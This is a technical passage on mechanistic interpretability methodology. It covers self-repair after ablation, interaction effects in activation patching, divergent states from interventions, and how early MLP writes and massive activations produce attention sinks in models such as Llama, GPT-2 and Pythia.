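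The study reports most of the test's limits. The doses of ±0.5 lie between the fitted ones, so predicting their effects is interpolation, and a quadratic curve fitted them better than the line did. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off for most directions. The study covers one kind of question at one answer token, and the ratio of 52 to 16 depends on how the directions were picked. A negative slope also doesn't mean that a component harms the verdict. One counterweight in Mistral opposes the core's signal but still supports the answer, contributing about 0.22 in the intact model, with a baseline of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08.

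The result did carry over to the name-mover circuit in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten later heads followed the law, all of them as counterweights. The head with by far the steepest slope was one that earlier researchers had found to suppress the word the model is about to predict.

### How far the two accounts conflict

Ahmad and colleagues agree with Rushing and Nanda on anti-erasure, since a neuron that subtracts 0.7 for every 1 the head adds is a counterweight with a slope of −0.7. They seem to disagree on normalisation, which Ahmad and colleagues found explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Ahmad and colleagues checked the strongest example in each of three models, and the 4.5% came from a dose far beyond −1. The largest share was 0.6% within the range where the response stays linear. Normalisation also can't explain why many counterweights went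 from a negative contribution to a positive one, because a change of scale doesn't change the sign.

But the two percentages come from different interventions. Deleting a component usually shortens the stream, while swapping an activation for its partner's value doesn't shorten it much and can lengthen it. Ahmad and colleagues say their check doesn't transfer to deletions, where they would still freeze the normalisation scale. Rushing and Nanda's result is more relevant to a deleted MLP write, and the change in scale at BOS is far larger than the few percent they dealt with.

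Under the dose account, Rushing and Nanda's results are noisy because each resample ablation delivers a different, unmeasured dose. This is plausible but untested on their data, because ordinary text has no matched partners from which to calculate a dose. The dose can't be calculated at BOS either, because the write there is identical on every prompt, so $\Delta=0$ and the formula divides by zero. The nearest substitute is to scale the write down in steps and plot how each later write responds.

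Such a plot would probably show at least the late MLP in Llama 2 7B that cancels the massive activation. If deleting the early MLP's output also stops this cancellation, the BOS vector may be nearly normal at the last layer. An experimenter who compared only final states would then find little effect, even though the deletion had greatly changed the vector across the thirty or so layers in between.

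### Interaction effects in patching

Swapping in values from another prompt doesn't avoid the problem. Let $Y(r,m)$ be the outcome when the rest of the model runs on prompt $r$ and the component's output comes from prompt $m$, with 1 for the original prompt and 0 for the other. One can damage a good run, which measures $Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)$, or repair a bad one, which measures $Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)$. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that these differ by an interaction term:

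$$\text{INT}=Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)-Y(0,1)+Y(0,0)$$

For the most important name mover in GPT-2 Small, repairing a bad run raised the logit difference by 2.575, while damaging a good run lowered it by only 0.294. The interaction is −2.281. A researcher who used only the second number would rank this head twelfth instead of first. (Redundancy makes INT negative but makes $I_{AB}$ positive, because INT compares a component with the rest of the model and $I_{AB}$ compares two deletions.)

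The interaction can be large enough that replacing more heads does less damage. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08, towards the wrong name, when the circuit's outputs have been replaced.

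Joint ablations also showed that the heads labeled "backup" behave differently from one another. With the name movers removed, one backup head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from hurting by 0.36 to helping by 0.24. Three others had about the same effect with or without the name movers, so they work alongside them all the time. Ahmad and colleagues' slopes fit this reasonably well. Both heads whose effects changed are clear counterweights, and one of the three whose effects didn't has a slope indistinguishable from zero.

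$I_{AB}$ can also be positive when neither component is a backup for the other. The circuit's negative name mover heads lower the right answer's logit, partly because of information from the S-inhibition heads. Ablating one S-inhibition head reduced the harm from a negative name mover from 1.25 to 0.62. That gives a positive interaction, although neither head can replace the other. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports redundancy and synergy separately for all 325 pairs of heads in the circuit, and it classes this combination as mainly redundant. A report of the interaction needs to include the single effects, because their signs show whether each component was helping.

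Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove that INT can't exceed the product of how far the component's output moves, how far everything else moves, and how sharply the later computation curves. When the two prompts differ only in a singular or plural word, the two ways of patching rank GPT-2 Small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. When the prompts differ in names, which is a larger change, the correlation in GPT-2 Medium is 0.15. Deleting a massive write is a far larger change than either, so there is no reason to expect its effects to add up.

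### A procedure for finding compensation

1. Delete the write, rerun the model, and record both the outcome and every later write at the same position. This gives the total effect.
2. Repeat the deletion with all later writes at that position held at their intact values, which gives the direct effect. A direct effect much larger than the total effect is evidence of self-repair, and the recorded writes show which sublayers changed.
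3. Repeat both runs with the normalisation scale frozen, by dividing by the root-mean-square size from the intact run. If the compensation disappears, it came from rescaling. At BOS, freezing every later scale leaves an input close to zero, so it is better to freeze one layer's scale at a time.
4. Delete each candidate MLP's write alone, then all of them together, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did for the stages in Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M.
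5. Calculate $I_{AB}$ for each text and report its average and interval alongside all the single and joint effects.

The candidates for step 4 should include MLPs that look unimportant. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component. They remove the known components first, then rank the others by how much their ablation effect grows. This method scored 0.941 at finding GPT-2's eight backup heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

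The search needs only two extra runs per candidate. Testing every combination of five MLPs would take 31 ablated runs. Testing only pairs would take fewer, but it could miss the answer, because if any one of three writes is enough, deleting two of them has no effect. Gong and colleagues tested attention heads, but the same calculation works for MLP writes.

To test a component suspected of compensating, the experimenter removes the original output again while holding the component's output at its value from the intact run. If the removal now changes the outcome, the component was compensating. When Gong and colleagues did this with the heads they had found, the margin between the names fell sharply.

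### When the outcome is attention

Unlike a single logit, a sink can recover partway through the model. A later MLP may write a new large vector at BOS, so that the sink forms a few layers late. Suppose the sink rate in a 32-layer model is normally 0.9 from layer 2 onwards, but after the deletion it is 0 until layer 6 and 0.9 from there. Averaged over layers 1 to 31, it falls only from 0.87 to 0.75. The necessity score is 0.13, below the cutoff of 0.2 suggested earlier, even though the sink vanished from four layers. A layer-by-layer plot of the sink rate and the BOS norm would show which layers lost the sink and which layer restored it.

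In the first layer after the deletion, the total and direct effects on attention are identical because no other sublayer has responded yet. Any self-repair at BOS has to begin later, so this layer is the cleanest place to test what the MLP writes.

The sink can still move to another token in that same layer, because the attention that BOS loses goes to the other tokens. If a head's attention to BOS falls from 90% to 2%, a comma that had 8% ends up with 78%, even though the comma's key and all the queries are unchanged. As with the rescaled logits, the apparent replacement comes from a normalising step.

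Other tokens can also become sinks. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) fed models long runs of a single repeated word, and in middle layers the repeated tokens drew about as much attention as the first token normally does. They also had unusually long vectors, which shrank when the researchers zeroed a few neurons. The mechanism that produces a large vector at the first token can therefore act at other positions, and deleting an MLP's output at position 0 doesn't prevent this.

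A moved sink makes the write seem fully necessary, which is the opposite of a late sink's effect. Either the concentration score from the first-token case or the highest sink score over all tokens at each layer would show the move.

Training may influence which outcome occurs. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) compared models trained with and without a BOS token at the start of every text. Models trained with BOS lost the sink when run without it. Models trained without BOS formed a slightly weaker sink at whichever token came first. Removing a token is a much bigger change than deleting one write, so this evidence is only indirect, but it suggests that a model trained with a fixed BOS is less likely to have a substitute. Running the same deletion on both kinds of model, with scores for every token, would test that.

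## When the ablated model enters states it never normally enters

An ablation can also wrongly suggest that the deleted output was responsible for a behavior. The deletion may put the later layers into a state that never occurred in training, where they no longer work properly. The attention sink might then vanish, or the model might stop answering "Seattle", but many other large disturbances would have had the same result.

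The risk of unnatural states is high at the BOS token. When the BOS token is fixed, position 0 has only one natural state in each layer, so any change to that state is unnatural, and deleting nearly the whole vector is a large change. The other tokens' states also become unusual, because attention heads that lose their sink write much more to the residual stream.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

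In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call an internal state divergent if natural inputs never produce it. They tested three common kinds of intervention on Llama-based models, and all three produced divergent states. A state can be divergent even if each of its values occurs naturally. For example, if the natural states fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

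Divergence is harmless to many claims if the later computation ignores it. Let $\psi$ be that computation and $X$ the set of natural states. The changes $v$ that make no difference form what Grant and colleagues call the behavioural null-space:

$$\mathcal N(\psi,X)=\{v:\ \psi(x+v)=\psi(x)\ \text{for all } x\in X\}$$

Doubling the length of the whole BOS vector comes close to this, because RMSNorm removes the extra length before the next sublayer reads it.

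Pernicious divergence either activates a hidden pathway (a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs) or changes behaviour only in contexts the experimenter didn't test.

Their example of a hidden pathway is a small circuit that reads a state $h$ of four numbers. It has three units, each of which outputs zero if its input is negative:

$$u_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5),\quad u_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-0.5),\quad u_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

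The circuit answers "A" if the units add up to more than zero. To turn B states into A states, the experimenter adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
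| First B state, changed: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, changed: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both changed states now give "A". The first does so through $u_3$, which no natural state activates, and the second through $u_1$, which natural A states also use. An experimenter who recorded only the answers would count both as successes.

Grant and colleagues suggest a safeguard, which is to move the changed state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. In both cases here, that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Its sum is 0, so the circuit no longer answers "A". This also undoes the successful intervention that used $u_1$, so the safeguard can reject an intervention that worked through a natural unit. The mixture is also the average of the two natural A states, so mean ablation can produce an unnatural state too.

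Adding a third answer, C, to the circuit shows the second form. Both $u_3$ and a separate context value favour C. When the context value is 0, the first changed state still gives "A". When the context value is 0.8, the same state gives "C", which no natural state would give at that value.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. The route through $u_3$ is enough to show that adding this vector can make the circuit answer "A", but it is no evidence about how the circuit normally recognises A.

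### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers had already argued over hidden pathways in subspace patching, which replaces a component's activity along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed through a direction the model doesn't use. Their toy network turns a number $x$ into the hidden state $(x,0,x)$ and outputs $2h_2+h_3$. This output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always zero, so the network outputs $x$.

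Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5. The natural signal runs through $h_3$, even though this result makes the direction seem to carry the input to the output. The patch used the difference in $h_1$, which has no effect by itself, to switch on $h_2$.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the John-and-Mary task. They trained a direction among the hidden units of one MLP, and patching along it reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching all of the MLP's hidden units increased the logit difference by 8%. Patching along a direction in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after a similar removal.

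Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. They regard the results as facts about how networks represent information, and they argue that the test would also reject genuine directions. In the toy network, $h_3$ is the genuine direction, but after they remove the part of it that can't affect the output, patching from input 5 into input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

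That figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the patch give 5 again, but the rescaled remainder of the dishonest direction also gives 5. With only one output, the two remainders point the same way, so the rescaled test can't distinguish them. The toy network therefore doesn't show whether the test works in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 coordinates.

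Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues consider a 46.7% shift large for one component, since several components usually share a signal. Wu and colleagues criticise a factual-recall experiment as well, because it trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, and such a direction probably wouldn't work for other facts.

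The two sides largely agree about what happens inside the network, but not about whether an explanation of it should include a route that natural inputs don't use. For a claim about the model's normal behaviour, the failure of the whole-MLP patch is good evidence against the direction. It isn't conclusive because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, two parts of the MLP's output could both carry the signal and cancel each other out.

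### Planting pathways to test the tests

In a real model, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by adding hidden pathways of their own to GPT-2 Small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each added unit computes

$$a(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot\tilde x-b),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the normalised input to a later MLP at the last token, $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u\cdot\tilde x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is silent on all of those prompts, but an intervention that pushes $\tilde x$ far enough along $u$ turns it on. If a successful intervention fails once the researchers switch the planted units off, it succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

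They ran 1,405,500 interventions on two main tasks: choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that", and choosing "is" or "are" after one like "The keys near the cabinet". They scored each detection method by its AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success than to a randomly chosen genuine one (0.5 is chance).

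The obvious method is to measure how far the changed state lies from natural states at the point of intervention. On the gender task, two distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, which is worse than chance. The wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change is enough to alter the decision through a planted pathway, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger change. On the verb task, the same measures never exceeded 0.62.

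Their own test looks at what happens downstream:

1. Run natural prompts and group them by the model's answer. For each later MLP neuron at the last token, record the range that covers all but the most extreme 0.2% of its values in each group.
2. Run the intervention and record the answer and its logit margin $D$.
3. Repeat the intervention while clamping each later neuron to its range for that answer. Work through the layers in order, so that each one receives the clamped results of those before it. Call the new margin $D_{\text{clamped}}$.
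4. Divide the lost margin by the typical margin on natural prompts:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \operatorname{sign}(D)\,(D-D_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\operatorname{median}|D_{\text{natural}}|}$$

If a typical margin is 2 and clamping reduces the intervention's margin from 3 to 0.5, the score is (3 − 0.5) / 2 = 1.25. A score this high means the decision depended heavily on neurons outside their usual ranges.

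This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. The setup partly guarantees these high scores, because one kind of pathway consisted of new units whose natural range is exactly zero. Clamping those units switches them off, which nearly matches Liu and Chen's definition of a wrong-mechanism success.

The harder case was a pathway spread over 128 existing neurons. Each neuron stayed within its natural range, so only their combination was unusual. The test scored 0.39 to 0.70 on this case in the three larger models. A variant that first moves each layer's activity towards similar natural activity raised the score to 0.73–0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. On the gender task, it scored only 0.48 for Qwen and 0.57 for GPT-2.

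In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, almost no successful interventions seemed to rely on out-of-range neurons. With standard methods, at most 0.8% scored above 1. The exception came when Liu and Chen trained directions in Qwen2.5 7B that had to avoid the most important natural ones. In one such experiment, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task scored above 1. They call these candidates because there is no planted pathway to confirm them.

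The low rates apply only to pathways the test can detect. With the same cutoff of 1, the test detected 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes in which planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed in range. It also measures only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention or acts at another token position.

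### What carries over to deleting an MLP's output

These studies tested patching and learned directions, not the deletion of an MLP's output, so their results apply only in part.

The toy-network problem doesn't carry over directly, because deleting an MLP's whole output removes both of any two parts that normally cancel, whereas a patch along one direction can separate them. Deletion can still separate the outputs of different components that normally cancel. Grant and colleagues give the example $y=h_1-h_2+\tfrac12(h_3+h_4)$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal on natural inputs, so they cancel. Changing only $h_2$ in (1, 1, 1, 1) from 1 to 3 takes $y$ from 1 to −1. Similarly, if an early MLP cancels part of the embedding, deleting the MLP's output leaves that part uncancelled, and the result may look like the loss of something the MLP contributed.

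There is less reason to worry that a deletion will exploit a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen planted such pathways and trained directions on the gender task. When the pathways drove individual neurons out of range, the directions got 81–100% of their successes through them, because gradient descent had found the easiest route to the answer. A deletion isn't found by this kind of search, but optimal ablation uses gradient descent to find its replacement constant, so it deserves more suspicion.

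Their results on distance still apply as a warning that a state can look normal and act through the wrong mechanism. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its interventions on Gemma 3 kept cosine similarities above 0.99 and changed vector lengths by no more than about 10%. Its better evidence is that interventions at other positions moved the state about as far but didn't have the same effect. A deletion at BOS can't pass the distance check, because the natural state there never varies.

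The clamping test is easiest to apply to factual recall. If deleting MLP outputs at "Space Needle" changes the answer to "London", the experimenter can take the neuron ranges from prompts that naturally produce "London". At BOS, each neuron has only one natural value, so clamping the later MLPs there restores their original outputs and nearly repeats the earlier direct-effect run. Clamping neurons at the other tokens would be more informative because their values vary. If the sink then returned, that would mean its disappearance had depended on unusual activity at those tokens.

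No later MLP has run before the first attention layer after the deletion. So if the intact Llama 3 8B has a sink in layer 1 and the layer-0 deletion removes it, a hidden pathway through a later MLP cannot be responsible. Normalisation still could be responsible, because it magnifies the rest of the BOS vector. The random-vector replacement described earlier tests that explanation.

### Separating a specific effect from general damage

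*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) sets criteria that transfer well to other ablations. Its experiments delete learned features that seem to detect grammatical errors. The deletion must change the model's response to ungrammatical sentences, leave its response to grammatical ones nearly stable, and affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones. The experiments compare this deletion with deleting an equal number of random features. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses a similar comparison in an image model to estimate how much effect any equally large disturbance at the same place would have.

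The quickest check is the model's overall loss. General damage is unlikely if the loss barely rises, but a sharp rise is ambiguous because the model may depend on the sink. Breaking the loss down by token can help. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) deleted directions that track how many characters a line contains, and the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. For factual recall, the loss should likewise rise at the answer and stay about the same elsewhere. Ablating at BOS gives no such prediction, because every later token can use the sink.

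A better check for sinks is whether other attention patterns survive. For each head, remove the BOS column and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1:

$$\beta_{ij}=\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\alpha_{i0}}\qquad(j\neq0)$$

The next step is to compare $\beta$ between the intact and ablated runs. Suppose that in the intact run a head gives 90% of its attention to BOS, 8% to the previous token and 2% to all the others. The previous token then has 80% of the non-BOS attention. If that share stays near 80% after the deletion, the head still selects the same token and has lost only its sink. If it falls to 15%, the deletion has disrupted more than the sink. The comparison has to use deeper layers, because in the first layer after the deletion all the non-BOS weights change by the same factor, which leaves $\beta$ unchanged.

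The experimenter can also scale down the output gradually and record the sink, the loss and $\beta$ at each step. A range of scales where the sink disappears while the loss and $\beta$ stay nearly normal would be strong evidence of a specific effect. If all three change together, scaling can't separate them. The most useful scales to test are near the one where the MLP's output is as long as the rest of the BOS vector, because the vector changes direction there. In the earlier scaling example, that scale is 0.01, and the cosine between the vector and the output falls from 0.95 at a scale of 0.03 to 0.29 at 0.003.

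For factual recall, the natural range to stay within is 1 to −1 on the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues. An effect that appears only at more extreme doses is weak evidence about how the model handles ordinary prompts.

The last check compares the ablated model with prompts on which the large output is naturally absent. Mistral 7B is a good candidate because it predicts text well without BOS, even though its first-token sink almost disappears. A sink may still form at another token. If deleting the large output with BOS present raised the loss sharply, the cause would more likely be the altered BOS state or the lack of a replacement sink than the missing first-token sink alone. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't allow this comparison, because its sink stays at the first token even without BOS.

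In factual recall, an invented landmark can serve as a baseline because the model has no stored location for it. Suppose the experimenter replaces the MLP outputs at "Space Needle" with their average over many landmarks. If the model has lost only the Space Needle's location, it should still guess a city, much as it does for the invented landmark. If it produces words that aren't places, the ablation has removed more than that fact.

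## From a successful ablation to a claim about mechanism

Suppose that deleting an early MLP's write at BOS removes the sink, no later layer rebuilds the vector, and the controls rule out general damage. The result still doesn't explain how the write produces the sink, because the deletion removes three properties of the BOS vector at once: its great length, its direction, and the few huge coordinates that account for most of the length.

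Because of RMSNorm, the write's length matters only relative to everything else at that position. The effect of its direction is harder to separate from the effect of its huge coordinates. If the huge coordinates hold a share $f$ of the squared length, the cosine between the whole vector and the part in those coordinates is $\sqrt f$. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) measured this share for the three largest coordinates of the sink token in Pythia 410M. It grew from 0.55 after 16,000 training steps to 0.99 at the end of training, which raises the cosine from 0.74 to 0.995. So in the finished model, those three coordinates almost entirely determine the vector's direction.

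### From an early MLP to a key that many queries match

Shangwen Sun and colleagues propose how an MLP's write leads to an attention sink. An early MLP amplifies one input direction, normalisation turns the result into nearly the same vector every time, and many attention heads learn to map that vector to a key that most queries match.

The pathway starts in the early MLP, where the SiLU function passes the first token's values through almost unchanged. Each output coordinate $j$ is then a sum of products of two linear functions of the normalised input $h$, which a symmetric matrix $S_j$ can summarise:

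$$m_j\approx\sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(j,i)}\,(r_i\cdot h)(u_i\cdot h)=h^\top S_j\,h$$

Here $r_i$ and $u_i$ are the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. For the massive coordinates, $S_j$ has one eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ far larger than the rest, and its eigenvector $s$ is nearly the same for all of them. If the RMSNorm gains are folded into the weights, $h$ has length $\sqrt d$. With $\theta$ as the angle between $h$ and $s$,

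$$m_j\approx\lambda_j\,(s\cdot h)^2=\lambda_j\,d\cos^2\theta.$$

(The paper prints the last expression without the square.) With $d=4{,}096$ and an invented $\lambda_j$ of 2.5, a token whose cosine with $s$ is 0.5 gets 2,560 in that coordinate, while a token with a cosine of 0.01 gets about 1.

The first token lines up with $s$ because early attention acts on it as a fixed linear map that turns almost any token at that position towards $s$. Shangwen Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary item at position 0 in seven models, and at least 98.4% of the items developed massive activations.

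Every massive coordinate contains the same factor $d\cos^2\theta$, which cancels when RMSNorm divides by the vector's length. If $\mathcal C$ is the set of massive coordinates, the normalised vector is close to a constant $c$:

$$c_j=\sqrt d\,\frac{\lambda_j}{\sqrt{\sum_{l\in\mathcal C}\lambda_l^2}}\quad(j\in\mathcal C),\qquad c_j=0\quad\text{otherwise}$$

A head's key for the token is therefore nearly constant too, and it is a combination of only a few rows of the head's key matrix:

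$$k_0\approx\sum_{j\in\mathcal C}c_j\,W_K^{(j)}$$

A sink forms in heads where most queries score higher with $k_0$ than with the other keys. Suppose a query's score for BOS exceeds its score for each of $n$ other tokens by $\Delta$, after the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. BOS then receives

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+n\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

of its attention. With 99 other tokens, a gap of 7 gives BOS 92%, and a gap of 0 gives it 1%.

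The evidence for these steps is uneven, and all of it comes from intact models. The amplifier is well supported because the large eigenvalues are visible in the weights. The constant vector is also well supported. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors of different massive tokens vary before the early MLP but have cosine similarities near 1 after it. For the match with queries, Shangwen Sun and colleagues show a t-SNE plot of one sink head and one ordinary head. t-SNE doesn't preserve the distances between high-dimensional points, so the plot is only suggestive. Gu and colleagues provide better support for this step with their finding that the first token's key has nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

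*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether the BOS vector has to be constant. It let the BOS token attend to the whole prompt at a single layer, which made the token's vector depend on the input. The sink weakened, and attention moved towards tokens with content. This fits the proposed pathway, but the edit also changes the direction of the BOS vector. If the edit comes before the early MLP, it may stop the massive activation from forming.

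### Clamping three coordinates

Li tested the huge coordinates more directly by holding the three largest at zero, or at their median for the layer, at every layer boundary, so that no later MLP could rebuild them. The texts were 128 tokens long and began with BOS. In Llama 3 8B, the three coordinates are 788, 1384 and 4062, the same three that Shangwen Sun and colleagues identified from the MLP weights.

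| Model | Attention to BOS, intact | With three coordinates clamped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.675 | 0.049 |
| GPT-2 | 0.547 | 0.550 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.640 | 0.713 |

Clamping three random coordinates in Llama left attention to BOS unchanged to three decimal places. Across the models, clamping random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms).

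Clamping the massive coordinates raised the loss in all three models, from 3.8, 3.4 and 3.2 nats to 8.3, 9.2 and 14.1. Li doesn't say which figure belongs to which model. If the figures follow the paper's usual order of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, the clamped Llama did worse than a uniform guess over its 128,256 vocabulary items, which would give a loss of 11.8 nats. So the sink disappeared from a model that could no longer predict text. GPT-2 and Pythia also broke down but kept their sinks, so a breakdown doesn't always remove a sink.

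In Llama, the clamp hardly changed the average attention of tokens to themselves (0.047 to 0.044) or to the previous token (0.046 to 0.040), so Li calls its effect surgical. But these results could also mean that the clamp changed more than the sink. The attention not going to BOS rose from 0.325 to 0.951, so if the clamp had removed only the sink, every other weight should have grown by a factor of about 2.9. Tokens' attention to themselves would then have been about 0.14, not 0.044.

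After the clamp, the typical head in Llama instead spread its attention almost evenly over the permitted tokens, regardless of content. The measured values are close to those of an exactly even split, which in a 128-token text averages 0.042 for BOS, 0.042 for the token itself and 0.035 for the previous token. The entropy of the attention weights rose from 1.37 to 3.84 nats, close to 3.88, the highest possible average over all positions.

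That might be what a sink head does when it loses its sink and has nothing else to attend to, or the clamp might also have damaged the other attention patterns. Separate results for heads with weak sinks would help to tell which explanation is right, because their patterns should survive if the clamp removed only the sink.

Eight texts are enough to show a fall as large as Llama's, but too few to interpret the small changes in the other two models. Pythia's rise of 0.073 may be real, but we can safely conclude only that its sink didn't collapse.

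The Pythia result agrees with the ablation by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who deleted the MLPs' entire outputs at BOS in layers 5 to 7 and found that the sink remained. The two experiments have different weaknesses, since later layers could still write something new after the deletion, while the clamp affected every token instead of BOS alone. Because the sink remained in both, Pythia's heads must be able to detect BOS by something other than its massive coordinates.

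McClendon and colleagues found slightly more dependence earlier in Pythia's training. At step 16,000, ablating one of the largest coordinates lowered attention to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015. Ablating the top three together lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of their separate effects, which suggests redundancy. The other coordinates still held 45% of the squared length at that step, so a distinctive direction remained after the ablation. They hold only 1% in the finished model, so a remaining direction can't explain why the sink survives there.

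In GPT-2, Li's result seems to conflict with that of Ran-Milo and colleagues, who cut the sink to 65% of its normal strength by zeroing the key weights at three massive coordinates. Normalisation could explain the difference. Zeroing the key weights leaves the massive values in the residual stream, where they continue to suppress everything else at the first token. Clamping removes them, so the position vector and other small components grow and may form a substitute key. If so, GPT-2 normally uses the massive coordinates for part of its sink but can use another signal when the massive values are removed.

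Li attributes the contrast between models to architecture, since Llama combines RMSNorm with rotary position encoding in every part of the queries and keys, while GPT-2 and Pythia 410M use LayerNorm. Comparing these three models isn't enough to establish this, because GPT-2 and Pythia 410M are also much smaller and older than Llama, and their MLPs have a different form.

The choice of random control matters too. Li's random coordinates were harmless, but when Shi and colleagues masked a random share of the first token's coordinates in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 56.0% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question. Masking the largest coordinates lowered it to 49.2%, about chance. Their own method, which masks the half of the coordinates with the largest RMSNorm gains, left accuracy at 81.0%. A random half will usually include some of the massive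 coordinates, so a clean control for them should exclude them from the random set.

### Training models without the massive activation

Ablation and clamping both act on a model that has already been trained. To test whether a model must develop massive activations to have sinks, Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, and changed one design choice at a time. Their sink ratio is the share of all heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average.

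| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalisation, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention layers in place of MLPs | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Input-dependent gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

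Sandwich normalisation adds a second RMSNorm at the output of each sublayer, which limits the length of the vector each sublayer writes. The query-key variant normalises the queries and keys instead of the whole input to attention. DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that squashes each coordinate separately. In all three cases, the largest activation fell by at least 86%, but the model still predicted text about as well as the baseline and kept a substantial sink ratio.

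The two sandwich results are weaker evidence than they look. Attention depends on a vector's direction, which a single coordinate of 520 can still largely determine. If the other 4,095 coordinates have a root-mean-square size of 1, the cosine between the vector and the large coordinate's axis is 0.99, and it would still be 0.82 if that coordinate were 92. These models may therefore use the same pathway with smaller values.

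DynamicTanh is the better test because it has no shared denominator, so a large coordinate can't shrink the others. The model therefore can't produce the sparse constant vector $c$ by making a few coordinates huge. Yet it had a higher sink ratio than the baseline, and Shangwen Sun and colleagues report that it still used the first token as its reference point. This is strong evidence that a model can learn sinks without the proposed pathway.

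The table's differences of one to four points from the baseline could easily have come from something else, since changing only the learning rate or the amount of training moved the sink ratio between 18.6% and 63.3%.

The last row shows the reverse. When the loss covered only positions far into a text, the largest activation grew tenfold while the sink ratio fell to 13%, so a massive activation isn't enough to produce widespread sinks. The input-dependent gate removed both massive activations and sinks, which suggests that sinks serve to switch heads off and that a model doesn't need them if it has another way to do so. Gates that didn't depend on the input left both largely in place.

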